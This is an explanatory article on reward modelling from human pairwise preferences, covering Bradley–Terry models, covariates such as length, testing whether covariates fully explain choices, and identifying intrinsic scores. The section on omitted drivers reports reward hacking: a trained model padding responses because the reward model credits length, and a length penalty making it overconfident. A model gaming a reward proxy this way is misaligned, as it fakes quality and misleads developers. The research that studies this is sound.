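# Whether measured covariates fully explain human preference judgments in reward modelling

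## Pairwise preferences, reward models and response covariates

Developers train AI language models partly on human judgments of their output. A person reads two responses to the same prompt and picks the better one. The developers fit a reward model to many thousands of these choices, so that it can give any response to a prompt a numerical score. They then train the language model to produce responses that score highly. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

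To study why people choose one response over another, researchers measure features of the responses, called covariates, such as the number of words, the formatting or the number of factual errors. Covariates can predict choices fairly well and still leave some preferences unexplained, because people may like or dislike particular responses for reasons that nobody measured. Data can contradict the hypothesis that a given set of covariates accounts for all the systematic variation in the choices, but testing it requires an explicit model of how scores relate to choices.

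### From judgments to data

People often find it much easier to compare two answers than to write an ideal one, as Liu, Shi and Sun point out in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), so comparisons are easier to collect, though they still take some work. In *HelpSteer3-Preference*, Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) gathered 40,476 pairs for Nvidia. They took prompts that real users had sent to chatbots, had two models from a pool of 17 respond to each, and required three to five people to judge each pair independently. Each annotator chose a point on a scale from −3 (the first response is much better) to 3 (the second is much better), with no zero, and wrote a sentence or two of justification.

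The team then kept the three judgments that agreed best, discarded the pair if those three differed by more than two points, and rounded their average to a whole number. Pairs with a rounded average of zero stayed in the public release but were not used to train the reward model. A single preference in the training data can therefore come from five judgments, some of them contradictory.

Other projects collect ratings and derive comparisons from them. In PRISM, a public dataset from late 2023, up to four models answered the same opening prompt and the participant rated each answer from 1 to 100. An answer rated 80 then counts as preferred to one rated 55. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) analyses 29,347 of these rated answers from 1,396 people, comparing answers only within a conversation so that the prompt and the rater stay fixed.

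### The Bradley–Terry model and the log loss

The usual model for such data is much older than language models. Hamilton, Tawn and Firth (2023), in *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model*, trace it to Zermelo, who worked it out for chess in 1928; Bradley and Terry rediscovered it independently in 1952. Each response i has a score s_i, and the probability that it beats response j is the logistic function of the difference between their scores:

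P(i beats j) = σ(s_i − s_j), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

In the Bradley–Terry model, two responses with equal scores each have a 50% chance of being preferred. A response that leads by 1 has a 73% chance, and one that leads by 2 has an 88% chance. Because the probability depends only on the difference between the scores, adding 5 to the score of every response to a prompt changes nothing. Comparisons can therefore show which response people prefer and how strongly, but not whether either response is good. Cattelan notes in *Models for Paired Comparison Data* (2012) that two people can make identical choices even if one likes all the options and the other likes none of them.

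*Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2024) gives one explanation of why a choice between two fixed texts would be random. In this explanation, every response has a fixed true value, and each annotator adds a personal bias to each response and picks the one with the higher total. If the difference between the two biases follows a logistic distribution, the share of annotators who pick response i is exactly the Bradley–Terry probability. If it follows a normal distribution, the result is Thurstone's 1927 model. Hamilton and colleagues remark that the two models usually fit real data about equally well.

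To choose the scores, one needs a measure of how badly they predict the observed choices. The log loss takes, for each comparison, the probability that the model gave to the response that actually won, and averages the negative logarithm of it over all n comparisons:

log loss = −(1/n) Σ log σ(s_winner − s_loser)

The log loss on a comparison is 0.11 if the model gave the winner a 90% chance, 0.69 if it gave it 50%, and 2.30 if it gave it 10%, so the loss penalises confident mistakes heavily. Minimising it is equivalent to maximum likelihood estimation, which picks the scores that make the observed choices most probable.

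Estimating a separate free score for each item works for ranking chatbots, where the items are models, but not for reward modelling, where they are responses. Each chatbot is compared many times. Sun and colleagues cite an arena with 130 models and more than 1.7 million comparisons, an average of over 26,000 per model. In reward modelling, N responses typically come with only N/2 comparisons, because each response is compared once, with one other response. The winner's free score then has no upper limit, since the loss keeps falling as its lead grows. Free scores also cannot be used to score new responses that nobody has compared yet, which is the purpose of a reward model.

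### Scores built from covariates

Covariates get round both problems. Let x_i1, …, x_ip be the measured features of response i, and let its score be a weighted sum of them:

s_i = β_1 x_i1 + … + β_p x_ip

Subtracting the same expression for response j gives

P(i beats j) = σ(β_1 (x_i1 − x_j1) + … + β_p (x_ip − x_jp))

This is ordinary logistic regression, with the differences between the two responses' features as predictors and no intercept. It estimates one weight per covariate instead of one score per response, so every pair in the dataset helps estimate the same few weights, even if no response appears twice. Cattelan credits the linear form to Springall's *Response Surface Fitting Using a Generalization of the Bradley‐Terry Paired Comparison Model* (1973), which applied it to food testing, where judgments are also subjective.

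In an example with two covariates and invented weights, a response's score rises by 0.4 for every extra 100 words and falls by 1.2 for every factual error. If response A is 100 words longer than response B and contains one more error, the score difference is 0.4 × 1 − 1.2 × 1 = −0.8, and A wins with probability σ(−0.8) = 1 / (1 + e^0.8) ≈ 0.31. To make up for its extra error, A would have to be 300 words longer than B. The linear form assumes that 100 extra words add as much to the score of a 900-word response as to that of a 50-word response, which may well be wrong.

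Features of the prompt or the annotator can matter only by changing the weight on something that differs between the two responses. Suppose that a covariate equals 1 when the prompt asks for computer code and 0 otherwise. Both responses answer the same prompt, so they have the same value, the difference is zero, and the covariate's weight drops out of the formula. The annotator's age drops out for the same reason. To account for the type of prompt, an analyst can, for instance, multiply the code indicator by length, which lets 100 extra words count for 0.4 on most prompts and 0.1 on coding prompts.

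Cattelan's running example, in which 303 Vienna students chose between six European universities for a semester abroad, has the same structure. The interaction between knowing Spanish and Barcelona being an option has a large positive weight, although knowing Spanish does not make a student prefer universities in general. Turner and Firth (2020) state the general rule in *Bradley-Terry Models in R* that a contest-specific predictor must act through an interaction with the players. Screen position can enter the formula directly, as home advantage does in their baseball data, because one response comes first and the other second.

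### Kinds of covariate

The simplest covariates are counts and other quantities that a program can compute from the text. Chen and colleagues computed twelve, including response length, formatting, refusal language, lexical diversity and positive sentiment. They designed some of these to stand in for attributes that PRISM had asked participants about beforehand, such as factuality or creativity. The features that the survey never mentioned, including length, formatting and refusals, were at least as strongly associated with the ratings. An analyst who measures only what people say they care about will therefore probably omit features that are associated with their ratings.

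Another option is to ask people to rate the attribute itself. PRISM participants rated the performance of their top-scoring answer on seven attributes, and such ratings are closer to what a reader perceives than a word count is. Because participants did not rate the losing answers this way, Chen and colleagues used an average of how other participants had perceived the model that wrote each one. That average cannot capture anything specific to a single response. A language model can rate every response cheaply, but its ratings reflect its own biases. Wang and colleagues note that GPT-4, which some preference datasets use in place of human annotators, tends to prefer its own responses.

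Most reward models in practice rely on embeddings, which are long lists of numbers that a neural network produces from a text. Liu and colleagues list embedding lengths from 768 numbers for the smallest GPT-2 to 12,288 for GPT-3. If the score is a weighted sum of those numbers, the reward model is still the logistic regression above, but with thousands of unnamed covariates. Developers usually adjust the whole network along with the weights. *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) combines embeddings with response length, refusal indicators, toxicity scores and the similarity between prompt and response. Embeddings can carry far more information than a dozen counts, but a good fit with them does not explain why people preferred one response to another. Whether covariates explain the choices therefore depends on which covariates are meant.

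### Why an omitted driver matters in training

Omitting a driver of preference matters when a model is trained on the fitted reward, because a correlated covariate can get credit for the driver's effect. *Causality as the Statistical Conscience of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) simulates a case in which people care only about content, but a hidden variable drives both content and length. The reward model is given an exact measure of length and a noisy measure of content, so it puts weight on length, and padding raises the reward without improving the response. Training on the reward can greatly amplify such errors. In the standard training objective, a constant β limits how far the model may drift from its starting point. At the optimum, if one response's reward exceeds another's by d, its odds against the other are e^(d/β) times what they were in the starting model. With β = 0.02, the value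 used in an experiment in *Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, 2026), a difference of 0.4 multiplies the odds by nearly half a billion, though a finite training run may not get that far. Correcting for one known feature may not be enough. When Lamparth and colleagues added a length penalty to the reward, responses became shorter, but the model also became overconfident and less accurate on open-ended factual questions, which did not happen without the penalty. They trained one small model against one reward model, so the size of the effect may not carry over to other models.

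### Comparison graphs, repeated labels and tests

A dataset's comparison graph, in which points are responses and links join the responses that people compared, helps determine what anyone can test with the dataset. An arena of chatbots forms one dense network. A typical reward modelling dataset consists of thousands of separate pairs, and a PRISM conversation with four rated answers forms a cluster of four points and six links. Fang, Han and colleagues (2026) note in *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model* that when each response has its own free score, an overall ranking is possible only if the graph is connected, so that a chain of comparisons links every pair of points. The graph's structure also limits what one can learn about a response's intrinsic score, the part of its score that the covariates do not explain.

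The other property is whether the data contain repeated labels, meaning several independent human judgments of the same pair. Suppose ten people judge responses A and B from the earlier example, and the two weights are known. If the covariates account for all systematic variation (the full-explanation hypothesis), each person picks A with probability 31%. If seven of the ten pick A, the p-value is 1.3%. This is the probability that seven or more people would pick A if the hypothesis were true, not the probability that the hypothesis is true.

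Suppose an analyst decides in advance to reject the hypothesis if seven or more people pick A. The size of this test, the probability that it rejects a true hypothesis, is then 1.3%. Its power, the probability that it rejects a false one, depends on how far A's real chance of winning is from the hypothesized chance. If an unmeasured quality of A raises its real chance to 60%, the test rejects only 38% of the time. Lowering the threshold to six raises the power to 63% and the size to 5.5%. With a single label, even a win for A has a p-value of 31%, so this pair alone could never lead to rejection at the customary 5% level.

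Tests on fitted models usually divide an estimate by its standard error, which measures how far the estimate would typically differ from the true value by chance. Cattelan uses this method to test whether the Vienna students preferred St. Gallen to Milan. In Thurstone's model, the estimated difference in score is 0.085 with a standard error of 0.043, which gives a ratio of 1.98 and a p-value of 0.02. If the true difference were exactly 0.085, a test of this kind with a size of 5% would detect it in only about 63% of such studies, so a failure to reject a hypothesis is weak support for it unless the test had a good chance of rejecting it if it were false.

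## What it means for covariates to explain preferences fully

For any prompt and any two responses to it, some share of people would prefer one response to the other. *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar, 2026) calls the full set of these shares the conditional preference distribution. The share for response A over response B is the fraction of all comparisons between them on that prompt that A won. This definition does not use scores, so it applies even if people's choices do not follow the Bradley–Terry model. Covariates explain preferences fully if these shares depend on the responses only through the covariates, though this claim has stronger and weaker versions.

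### Three claims

Let x_i stand for all the covariates of response i, including any interactions with the prompt. The strongest version is the linear-score claim, under which each response's score is a weighted sum of its covariates:

P(i beats j) = σ(β·x_i − β·x_j)

*Covariate Assisted Entity Ranking with Sparse Intrinsic Scores* (Fan, Hou and Yu, 2024) starts from a larger model in which the score is α_i + β·x_i. It tests the linear-score claim as the hypothesis that every intrinsic score α_i is zero.

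The score-function claim replaces the weighted sum with any function f of the covariates:

P(i beats j) = σ(f(x_i) − f(x_j))

The conditional-independence claim drops scores altogether and requires only that some function g of the two sets of covariates gives the probability:

P(i beats j) = g(x_i, x_j)

Covariates explain preferences fully if someone who knows the covariates of both responses could not predict the choice any better by also reading the texts. Let g(a, b) be the probability that a response with covariates a is chosen over one with covariates b. Because one of the two responses must win, g(a, b) and g(b, a) add up to 1.

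Each claim implies the next, but neither converse holds. A weighted sum is a function of the covariates, so the linear-score claim is a special case of the score-function claim. The expression σ(f(x_i) − f(x_j)) depends only on the two sets of covariates, so it is a possible g.

If people prefer medium-length responses, the score-function claim can hold while the linear one fails. Suppose length is the only covariate and the score is −0.25(L − 3)², where L is the length in hundreds of words. Responses of 100, 300 and 500 words then score −1, 0 and −1, so the 300-word response beats either of the others 73% of the time. A linear score would need a weight of 0.5 on length to match the win rate against the 100-word response, and −0.5 to match the win rate against the 500-word response. Length fully explains preferences here, but a sufficiently powerful test would still reject the linear-score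 claim. Adding L² as a second covariate fixes the model, with weights of 1.5 on L and −0.25 on L². A rejection can therefore result from the wrong formula even when no covariate is missing.

A preference cycle satisfies the conditional-independence claim but not the score-function claim. Tversky (1969), in *Intransitivity of Preferences*, gave a rule that produces such a cycle from two measured attributes, and the same rule can be applied to responses. Suppose responses A, B and C have accuracy ratings of 2, 3 and 4 and clarity ratings of 6, 4 and 2. Annotators prefer the more accurate response if the accuracy ratings differ by more than one point, and otherwise the clearer one. They therefore prefer A to B and B to C for clarity, but C to A for accuracy. The ratings determine every comparison, but no scores can put A above B, B above C and C above A.

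Tversky produced such cycles with gambles. He screened 18 Harvard undergraduates, kept the eight whose choices looked most likely to be cyclic, and had each judge every pair of five gambles 20 times. One student preferred each gamble to the next in the series 75% to 85% of the time, but preferred the last to the first 85% of the time. The cycles were statistically significant for five of the eight students. This is evidence that cycles are possible but not that they are common, because Tversky designed the gambles to produce cycles and cited seven earlier experiments that had found no significant ones.

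Scores can also fail without any cycle. *Moderate Utility* (He and Natenzon, 2023) describes an experiment in which prison inmates tried to pick the larger of two rectangles. When two rectangles had equal areas, the inmates chose each half the time. They chose a third, slightly larger rectangle 85% of the time over the one with a similar shape, but only 67% of the time over the one with a different shape. No scores can produce these numbers, because two rectangles that tie must have equal scores and must then do equally well against the third. The paper's explanation is that similar options are easier to compare. Its model divides the difference in value by a distance between the two options, so the same difference counts for less when the options have little in common.

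This could easily happen with text. Nearly everyone would choose the corrected version of an answer over a copy with one wrong date, but the correction might hardly affect how often people prefer the answer to one written in a completely different style. He and Natenzon give further examples from lotteries and from the mating choices of frogs, and they quote a review that found that people often violate the pattern that scores imply. None of this evidence concerns AI responses, but it makes the score-function claim doubtful as an exact statement. The claim may still be a good approximation.

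### Two responses with identical covariates

Suppose the covariates are length and number of factual errors, and responses A and B each have 200 words and one error. A gets the year of a battle wrong, while B recommends mixing bleach with ammonia. Under the score-function claim, A and B have the same score, so people must split evenly between them, and both must have the same chance of beating any third response.

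The conditional-independence claim has the same two consequences, as long as the order on the screen is random. If a stands for the covariates that A and B share, then g(a, a) + g(a, a) = 1, so each wins half the time. Against a third response with covariates c, both win with probability g(a, c). If either consequence fails, all three claims are false for these covariates, and neither a cycle nor the wrong formula can explain the failure. Testing these consequences doesn't require estimating any weights. If nine out of ten people prefer A to B, the two-sided p-value for an even split is 2.1%. In the model of Fan and colleagues, a true share of 90% would mean that A's intrinsic score exceeds B's by log 9, or about 2.2.

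An even split between two responses with identical covariates is not enough to show that the covariates explain preferences fully. If area were the only covariate in the rectangle experiment, preferences would split evenly between the two rectangles of equal area. Only the comparisons with the third rectangle would reveal that shape also matters.

If the analyst adds the severity of each error to the list of covariates, A and B no longer match, so the 9–1 split is not evidence against the longer list. Each added covariate also makes exact matches rarer, so an analyst with a long list usually has to compare responses that match only roughly or rely on a fitted model.

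### When scores exist, and what fitting finds when they do not

Pukdee and colleagues prove that a Bradley–Terry model can represent a conditional preference distribution exactly when each response to a prompt has a positive number h such that the odds of A beating B are h_A / h_B. The score is then log h. Odds therefore multiply along a chain. If A beats B at odds of 2 to 1 and B beats C at 3 to 1, A must beat C at 6 to 1, or 86% of the time. The score-function claim also requires h to depend only on the covariates.

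The condition applies only to pairs that can occur in the data. If each response appears in only one pair, as is typical in reward modelling, and neither response in a pair is certain to win, suitable numbers always exist. Such data can therefore contradict the Bradley–Terry form only in combination with a particular set of covariates.

Scores are guaranteed to exist if the winning and losing responses to each prompt come independently from two separate sources, such as a strong model and a weak one. The score of a response is then the logarithm of how many times more often the first source produces it than the second. Pukdee and colleagues warn that the Bradley–Terry model may be wrong if someone makes the winning response by editing the losing one. In that situation, He and Natenzon would also expect comparisons to be unusually easy.

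Developers can fit the model whether or not suitable scores exist. Pukdee and colleagues show that the expected log loss has two parts. One comes from the randomness of the choices, and no model can remove it. The other is the average Kullback–Leibler divergence between the true and fitted probabilities, a measure of mismatch that is zero only if the two agree. Fitting minimises this average, which weights each pair by how often it appears in the data. If no model in the family matches the true probabilities, the fitted model therefore depends on which pairs people compared.

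The preference for medium length illustrates this. If every comparison is between a 100-word response and a 300-word response, the fitted weight on length is 0.5 per 100 words. If every comparison is between a 300-word response and a 500-word response, it is −0.5. If three quarters of the comparisons are of the first kind and the rest are of the second, the weight is about 0.24, and the model predicts a 62% chance that the longer response is preferred in every pair. The true chance is 73% in the first kind and 27% in the second.

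Pukdee and colleagues checked the theory in a simulation with 16 items. They altered a set of Bradley–Terry probabilities so that no scores could reproduce them but the best-fitting scores stayed the same. After 131,072 comparisons, the fitted scores were close to the best-fitting scores for both sets of probabilities, but the average error in the fitted probabilities was 2.8 percentage points for the original set and 6.6 points for the altered one. More data had reduced the error from 10.2 points at 128 comparisons, but could not remove the part that came from using the wrong model.

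### Accuracy and causation

Because choices are partly random, covariates can explain preferences fully and still predict them poorly. Suppose that every pair is a 60/40 choice and that the covariates always identify the favourite. The best possible accuracy is then 60%, and the best possible log loss is 0.673, barely below the 0.693 from predicting 50/50 for every pair. The covariates still explain the preferences fully, because even someone who had read both texts could not predict the choices better.

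With one label per pair, it is hard to tell a case where every choice is a 60/40 split from one where people agree unanimously about every pair for reasons nobody measured, and the response predicted from the covariates wins 60% of the pairs. The best accuracy from the covariates is 60% in both cases, but in the second, the unmeasured reasons would predict the other 40% of outcomes. Repeated labels distinguish the two cases, because two people judging the same pair agree 52% of the time in the first and always in the second.

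High accuracy does not prove that covariates fully explain preferences either. Suppose the covariates give the favourite a 90% chance of being chosen in every pair, but an unmeasured quality makes the true chance 99% in half the pairs and 81% in the other half. Measuring that quality would leave accuracy at 90%, because the favourite in each pair would stay the same. It would lower the log loss from 0.325 to 0.271, an improvement more than twice as large as the gap between guessing and a perfect model in the 60/40 case. The share of preference that covariates explain therefore needs a measure other than accuracy.

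Covariates can explain preferences fully without causing them. Suppose people care only about worked examples, each example takes exactly 80 words, and nothing else affects the length of a response. Length then gives the right probability for every pair, and an analyst who measured only length would correctly conclude that nothing else helps to predict the choices. Padding would still not improve a response, as in the simulation described earlier, and once a language model learns to pad, length no longer tracks the number of examples and stops explaining the choices. The hypothesis therefore depends on the population of responses as well as the people judging them, so it can hold for the training data but fail for the trained model's responses.

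### Why a test needs assumptions

The conditional-independence claim assumes the least, but it cannot be tested directly if the covariates are continuous. Suppose that a test rejects the claim at most 5% of the time under every distribution in which the label is independent of the text given the covariates. *The Hardness of Conditional Independence Testing and the Generalised Covariance Measure* (Shah and Peters, 2018) proves that the test then also rejects at most 5% of the time under every distribution in which the text does matter, so it does no better than rejecting at random one time in 20. This holds for any sample size, even though a preference label has only two values.

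The proof encodes information about the text in the covariates. Suppose that people like humour, which nobody measured, and that the only covariate is a readability score such as 61.3. Suppose also that, in an imagined world, the score's digits from the tenth decimal place onwards encode how funny the response is. The score then determines the humour, so it explains preferences fully, although through an extremely jagged function. For any given test, the code can start far enough down the digits that the test rejects about as often in the imagined world as in the real one. A test that usually detected the humour in the real world would therefore usually reject a true hypothesis in the imagined one, which would violate the limit that its size places on false rejections.

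Sutherland (2026), in *Conditional Independence Is Not (Quite) Pointwise Testable*, examines a weaker guarantee, under which the size only has to approach 5% for each distribution separately as the data grow. Any such test still has long-run power barely above 5% against some dependent distributions. But Sutherland also constructs such a test whose power approaches 100% whenever the dependence exceeds a threshold chosen in advance. However, no amount of data ensures that the test's size is close to 5% for every distribution at once.

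Testing becomes possible once the analyst rules out implausible behaviour, such as annotators responding to the tenth decimal place of a readability score. The linear-score claim is a very strong restriction because it leaves only a few weights unknown. *Testing conditional independence under isotonicity* (2025) considers a restriction on shape, which for preferences might be that an extra factual error never improves a response's chances. Applied to length, the same restriction would exclude a plausible preference for medium-length responses along with the absurd cases.

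Covariates with few distinct values avoid the problem, since an analyst can group comparisons with identical covariates and check whether the text predicts the label within each group. Kim, Neykov and colleagues (2021), in *Local permutation tests for conditional independence*, prove that this works only if the same values recur often enough. Suppose each response has 12 independent covariates, each with ten equally likely levels, which makes 10²⁴ possible combinations for a pair of responses. With 10,000 comparisons, their bound limits the power of any valid test at the 5% level to less than 6%. Real covariates cluster, so matches would be more common, but whole-number covariates are clearly not enough by themselves to avoid the problem.

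If preferences change smoothly with the covariates, comparisons with similar covariates can be used in place of exact matches. The test that Kim and colleagues study sorts comparisons into bins with similar covariates and shuffles the labels within each bin to see what chance alone would produce. Wide bins can cause false rejections, because a response of 300 words and one of 340 may differ in appeal just because of their length. If the bins are too narrow, though, they contain too few comparisons for the test to detect much. Larger datasets need narrower bins to keep the false rejection rate under control, because more data makes even small differences within a bin detectable.

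Shah and Peters propose a test that relies on prediction instead. The analyst picks a feature that is not among the covariates, such as a humour rating, and uses the covariates to predict both the difference in humour between the two responses and the label. The analyst multiplies the two prediction errors for each comparison and checks whether the products average to zero. The test's false positive rate is approximately right in large samples if the product of the two mean squared errors shrinks faster than 1/n, where n is the number of comparisons, and some milder conditions hold. This requirement is much easier to judge than an assumption about the whole distribution. The test can miss a feature whose effects cancel out, for example if humour helps in casual conversations and hurts equally in medical ones.

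In practice, poor predictions may be a bigger danger than hidden digits. *On the Hardness of Conditional Independence Testing In Practice* (He, Pogodin and colleagues, 2025) argues that the theorem does not seem to explain why popular tests often fail on real problems, and traces false rejections largely to errors in predicting from the covariates. An analyst can avoid some of this risk by running an experiment. If someone writes two versions of a response with identical covariates and a coin flip decides which one each annotator sees, the analyst knows the distribution of the text given the covariates. Sutherland lists this as one case where tests with an exact size exist.

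### When the covariates are an embedding of the whole text

The hidden digits are artificial when the covariate is a readability score, but they come close to describing a real embedding. Two different texts almost always have different embeddings, even if only in the later decimal places. The embedding then identifies the text, so the text cannot add any information. This makes the conditional-independence claim true by construction, regardless of what people prefer or why. The score-function claim is nearly as uninformative, because a function of the embedding can give each text any score. It can fail only if no scores fit the choices, as when the choices form a cycle.

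The linear-score claim can still be tested, but only with enough data. With GPT-3's 12,288-number embeddings and only 10,000 separate pairs, some set of weights will generally give the winner the higher score in every pair, even if the annotators chose by tossing coins. Fan and colleagues assume fewer covariates than responses partly for this reason. If there are d covariates and up to k responses may have non-zero intrinsic scores, they require at least 2k + d + 1 responses, or 12,489 when k = 100 and d = 12,288.

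With enough data, a rejection would mean only that a weighted sum of the embedding does not extract the relevant information, whereas a dozen named features might not contain that information at all. Pukdee and colleagues trained linear reward models of this kind on embeddings from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, using 10,000 pairs from each of four preference datasets. The models agreed with the labels of a common test set between 74% and 82% of the time, depending on the training data. Those labels came from another reward model, so disagreement among human judges of the test pairs cannot explain the shortfall. The more likely reasons are the linear form, the limited training data and the differences between the datasets.

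## The intrinsic score of a response and when it can be identified

In the larger model of Fan and colleagues, a response's score is its intrinsic score plus the part that its covariates explain:

s_i = α_i + β·x_i

With n responses and d covariates, this model has n intrinsic scores (α) and d weights (β), so n + d unknowns. Comparisons depend only on differences between the responses' total scores, and only n − 1 of those differences are independent. That leaves the model d + 1 equations short, and more data cannot help, because even knowing every choice probability exactly would give only n − 1 independent equations. α and β are therefore not identified, and the analyst needs further restrictions to separate them.

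### Many splits of the same scores

Suppose four responses to a prompt have scores of 1.0, 0.2, 0.4 and −0.6, and only responses 1 and 2 contain bullet lists. The single covariate equals 1 for a response with a list and 0 otherwise. An analyst could set the list effect to zero and treat all four scores as intrinsic, or set it to 2 and lower the intrinsic scores of responses 1 and 2 to −1.0 and −1.8. Under either split, response 1 beats response 3 with probability σ(0.6), or 65%, and the probabilities for all other pairs also stay the same. In general, adding c to a covariate's weight and subtracting c·x_i from each intrinsic score, where x_i is the covariate's value for response i, leaves every preference probability unchanged, so observed preferences cannot distinguish between the splits.

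The full-explanation hypothesis holds if some set of weights reproduces all the score differences without intrinsic scores. It fails here because responses 1 and 2 have the same covariate but their scores differ by 0.8. This result does not depend on how the analyst splits the scores, but which responses people like or dislike for unmeasured reasons, and by how much, does.

Most reward models avoid this problem because they have no intrinsic scores. In models that do, some weights are still identified without any restriction. Fang and colleagues explain that an item's own score can absorb any covariate that stays the same in all its comparisons, and recommend covariates that vary between comparisons. *Statistical ranking with dynamic covariates* (2024) builds its model on such covariates. Screen position is an example in preference data. Suppose people choose A over B 70% of the time when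 A comes first and 60% of the time when it comes second. The log odds are 0.85 and 0.41. Half the difference between the log odds, 0.22, is the advantage of coming first, whatever the two intrinsic scores are. The average of the log odds, 0.63, is A's lead in score.

*Inference in a generalized Bradley-Terry model for paired comparisons with covariates* (2025) gives a general condition for identifying intrinsic scores. With n + 1 items, p covariates and one item's score fixed at zero, the matrix that describes the comparisons must have rank n + p, so no covariate can duplicate information already in the item scores. Length, formatting and factual errors fail this condition because they are the same every time a response is judged. If experts and novices judged the same pairs, and the intrinsic scores are assumed to be the same for both groups, an analyst could at most learn how the weight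 on length differs between the groups.

Replacing the weighted sum with a free function f makes the problem worse. If no two responses have the same covariates, f can account for every score, leaving nothing for α to explain. *Deep Ranking with Heterogeneous Effects* (2026) combines item scores with such a function and has to add further constraints, including one that centres the covariate effects.

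### Intrinsic scores orthogonal to the covariates

Fan, Hou and Yu (2022), in *Uncertainty Quantification of MLE for Entity Ranking with Covariates*, supply the missing d + 1 equations by requiring

Σ α_i = 0 and Σ α_i x_i = 0

The intrinsic scores must sum to zero and be orthogonal to each covariate, which here means uncorrelated with it across the n responses. The residuals of an ordinary least-squares regression with an intercept meet the same two conditions. If the analyst knew the true scores, regressing them on the covariates with an intercept would therefore give the weights as coefficients and the intrinsic scores as residuals.

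In the bullet-list example, the average score is 0.6 with a list and −0.1 without one. The list effect is the difference, 0.7, and each response's intrinsic score is its distance from its group's average.

| Response | Bullet list | Score | List effect | Intrinsic score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | yes | 1.0 | 0.7 | 0.4 |
| 2 | yes | 0.2 | 0.7 | −0.4 |
| 3 | no | 0.4 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 4 | no | −0.6 | 0 | −0.5 |

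The last two columns add up to 1.1, 0.3, 0.5 and −0.5. These are all 0.1 higher than the original scores, so they imply the same choices.

The 2022 paper proves that this split is unique as long as no covariate is constant or an exact linear combination of the others. For example, word count and character count could both be covariates unless every response had the same average word length. But the split is unique only by convention, because the comparisons would look the same if the true list effect were zero and responses 1 and 2 were better on average for other reasons.

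The result also assumes that the comparison graph is connected. When people compare responses only within a prompt, each prompt's scores have their own arbitrary constant, so the intrinsic scores have to sum to zero within each prompt. If a prompt has only two responses, their intrinsic scores are equal and opposite. An analyst may be able to show that people prefer one for unmeasured reasons, but not whether they like that response or dislike the other.

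### At most k non-zero intrinsic scores

Fan and colleagues (2024) instead allow at most k of the n intrinsic scores to be non-zero. They prove that α and β are then identified if the covariates are "non-degenerate" and the earlier requirement, 2k + d + 1 ≤ n, holds.

The proof starts from two splits that give the same choice probabilities. Each split has at most k non-zero intrinsic scores, so at least n − 2k responses have an intrinsic score of zero in both. The inequality guarantees at least d + 1 such responses. Their scores differ only because of the covariates, so both sets of weights must produce the same differences. If the covariates of d + 1 of these responses vary in d independent directions, the two sets of weights must be equal, and therefore so must the intrinsic scores.

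The paper states non-degeneracy as a property of the whole covariate matrix, but the proof requires it for a subset of responses that nobody can pick in advance. Every group of n − 2k responses must therefore contain d + 1 whose covariates vary in d independent directions, which full rank of the whole matrix does not guarantee. If some group does not, a combination of the covariates is constant across that group, and two different sets of k intrinsic scores can divide its variation over the other 2k responses between them.

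The bullet-list covariate shows how this can go wrong. With four responses, one covariate and k = 1, the inequality holds with equality (2 + 1 + 1 = 4), and the whole matrix has full rank. Suppose the scores are 1, 0, 0 and 0. People may be indifferent to lists but especially like response 1, so that α = (1, 0, 0, 0), or lists may add 1 to the score while people dislike response 2, so that α = (0, −1, 0, 0). Both explanations fit perfectly with a single non-zero intrinsic score. The group that causes the problem is responses 3 and 4, neither of which has a list. The 2022 restriction would give a third answer, with a list effect of 0.5 and intrinsic scores of 0.5, −0.5, 0 and 0.

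For a single yes-or-no covariate, the condition requires more than 2k responses to have the feature and more than 2k to lack it. If an analyst allows for k = 20 exceptional responses among 1,000, an indicator for refusals needs at least 41 refusals. Word count on its own is less of a problem because few responses have exactly the same length.

Even when the condition holds, the two restrictions can give different estimates. Suppose five of ten responses have lists, people are indifferent to lists, and all ten scores are zero except that one list response scores 1. With k = 2, the sparse restriction recovers a list effect of zero and a single nonzero intrinsic score of 1. Attributing the score to lists instead would require intrinsic scores of −1 for the other four list responses, which is more than k allows. Under the orthogonal restriction, the list effect is 0.2, the exceptional response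 has an intrinsic score of 0.8, and the other four list responses have −0.2 each, although nothing is unusual about them. The 0.2 is the difference between the group averages, but it would be a misleading estimate of how much people like lists.

The sparse answer is better here only because the true departure is sparse. In the earlier example with scores of 1.0, 0.2, 0.4 and −0.6, at least two intrinsic scores must be non-zero, because the scores differ within both groups. The list effect is −0.2, 0.6, 0.8 or 1.6, depending on which response in each group the analyst treats as the exception. Four responses are too few to choose between these values, because k = 2 requires at least six.

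Fan and colleagues motivate sparsity with earlier work on portfolio selection and Pokémon battles, in which models with sparse intrinsic scores sometimes predicted better. This is weak evidence that most intrinsic scores are exactly zero, because setting small, noisy estimates to zero can improve predictions even when the true values are nonzero. It is also little evidence about AI responses. A quality such as humour or warmth varies across nearly all responses, so leaving it out of the covariates would normally produce nonzero intrinsic scores for most of them.

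Researchers have restricted these models in other ways. *High-dimensional covariate-assisted ranking* (2026) assumes that only some covariates matter, so it imposes sparsity on their weights. Random-effects models treat the intrinsic scores as draws from a common distribution.

### Where the effect of an unmeasured driver goes

Suppose people care about a quality w_i that nobody measured, so that the true score is β·x_i + γw_i. A regression of w on the covariates splits it into a part that they predict and a remainder r_i that is uncorrelated with them:

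w_i = a + δ·x_i + r_i

Substituting this into the score gives

s_i = γa + (β + γδ)·x_i + γr_i

The constant γa has no effect on choices, so under the orthogonal restriction the weights are β + γδ and the intrinsic scores are γr_i. The covariates' weights absorb the part of the driver that the covariates predict, and the intrinsic scores contain only the remainder.

Suppose each extra 100 words adds 0.1 to a response's score, and each point of warmth on some rating scale adds 0.5. The analyst measures length but not warmth, and responses tend to be 0.4 points warmer for each extra 100 words.

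| Length in words | Warmth | Warmth predicted from length | True score | Intrinsic score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3.0 | 2.5 | 1.6 | 0.25 |
| 200 | 2.4 | 2.9 | 1.4 | −0.25 |
| 300 | 2.8 | 3.3 | 1.7 | −0.25 |
| 400 | 4.2 | 3.7 | 2.5 | 0.25 |

The weight on length is 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.3 per 100 words, three times its true effect. The intrinsic scores equal half the difference between each response's actual and predicted warmth. If warmth had followed length exactly, the scores would all have been zero, as in the earlier case of the 80-word worked examples.

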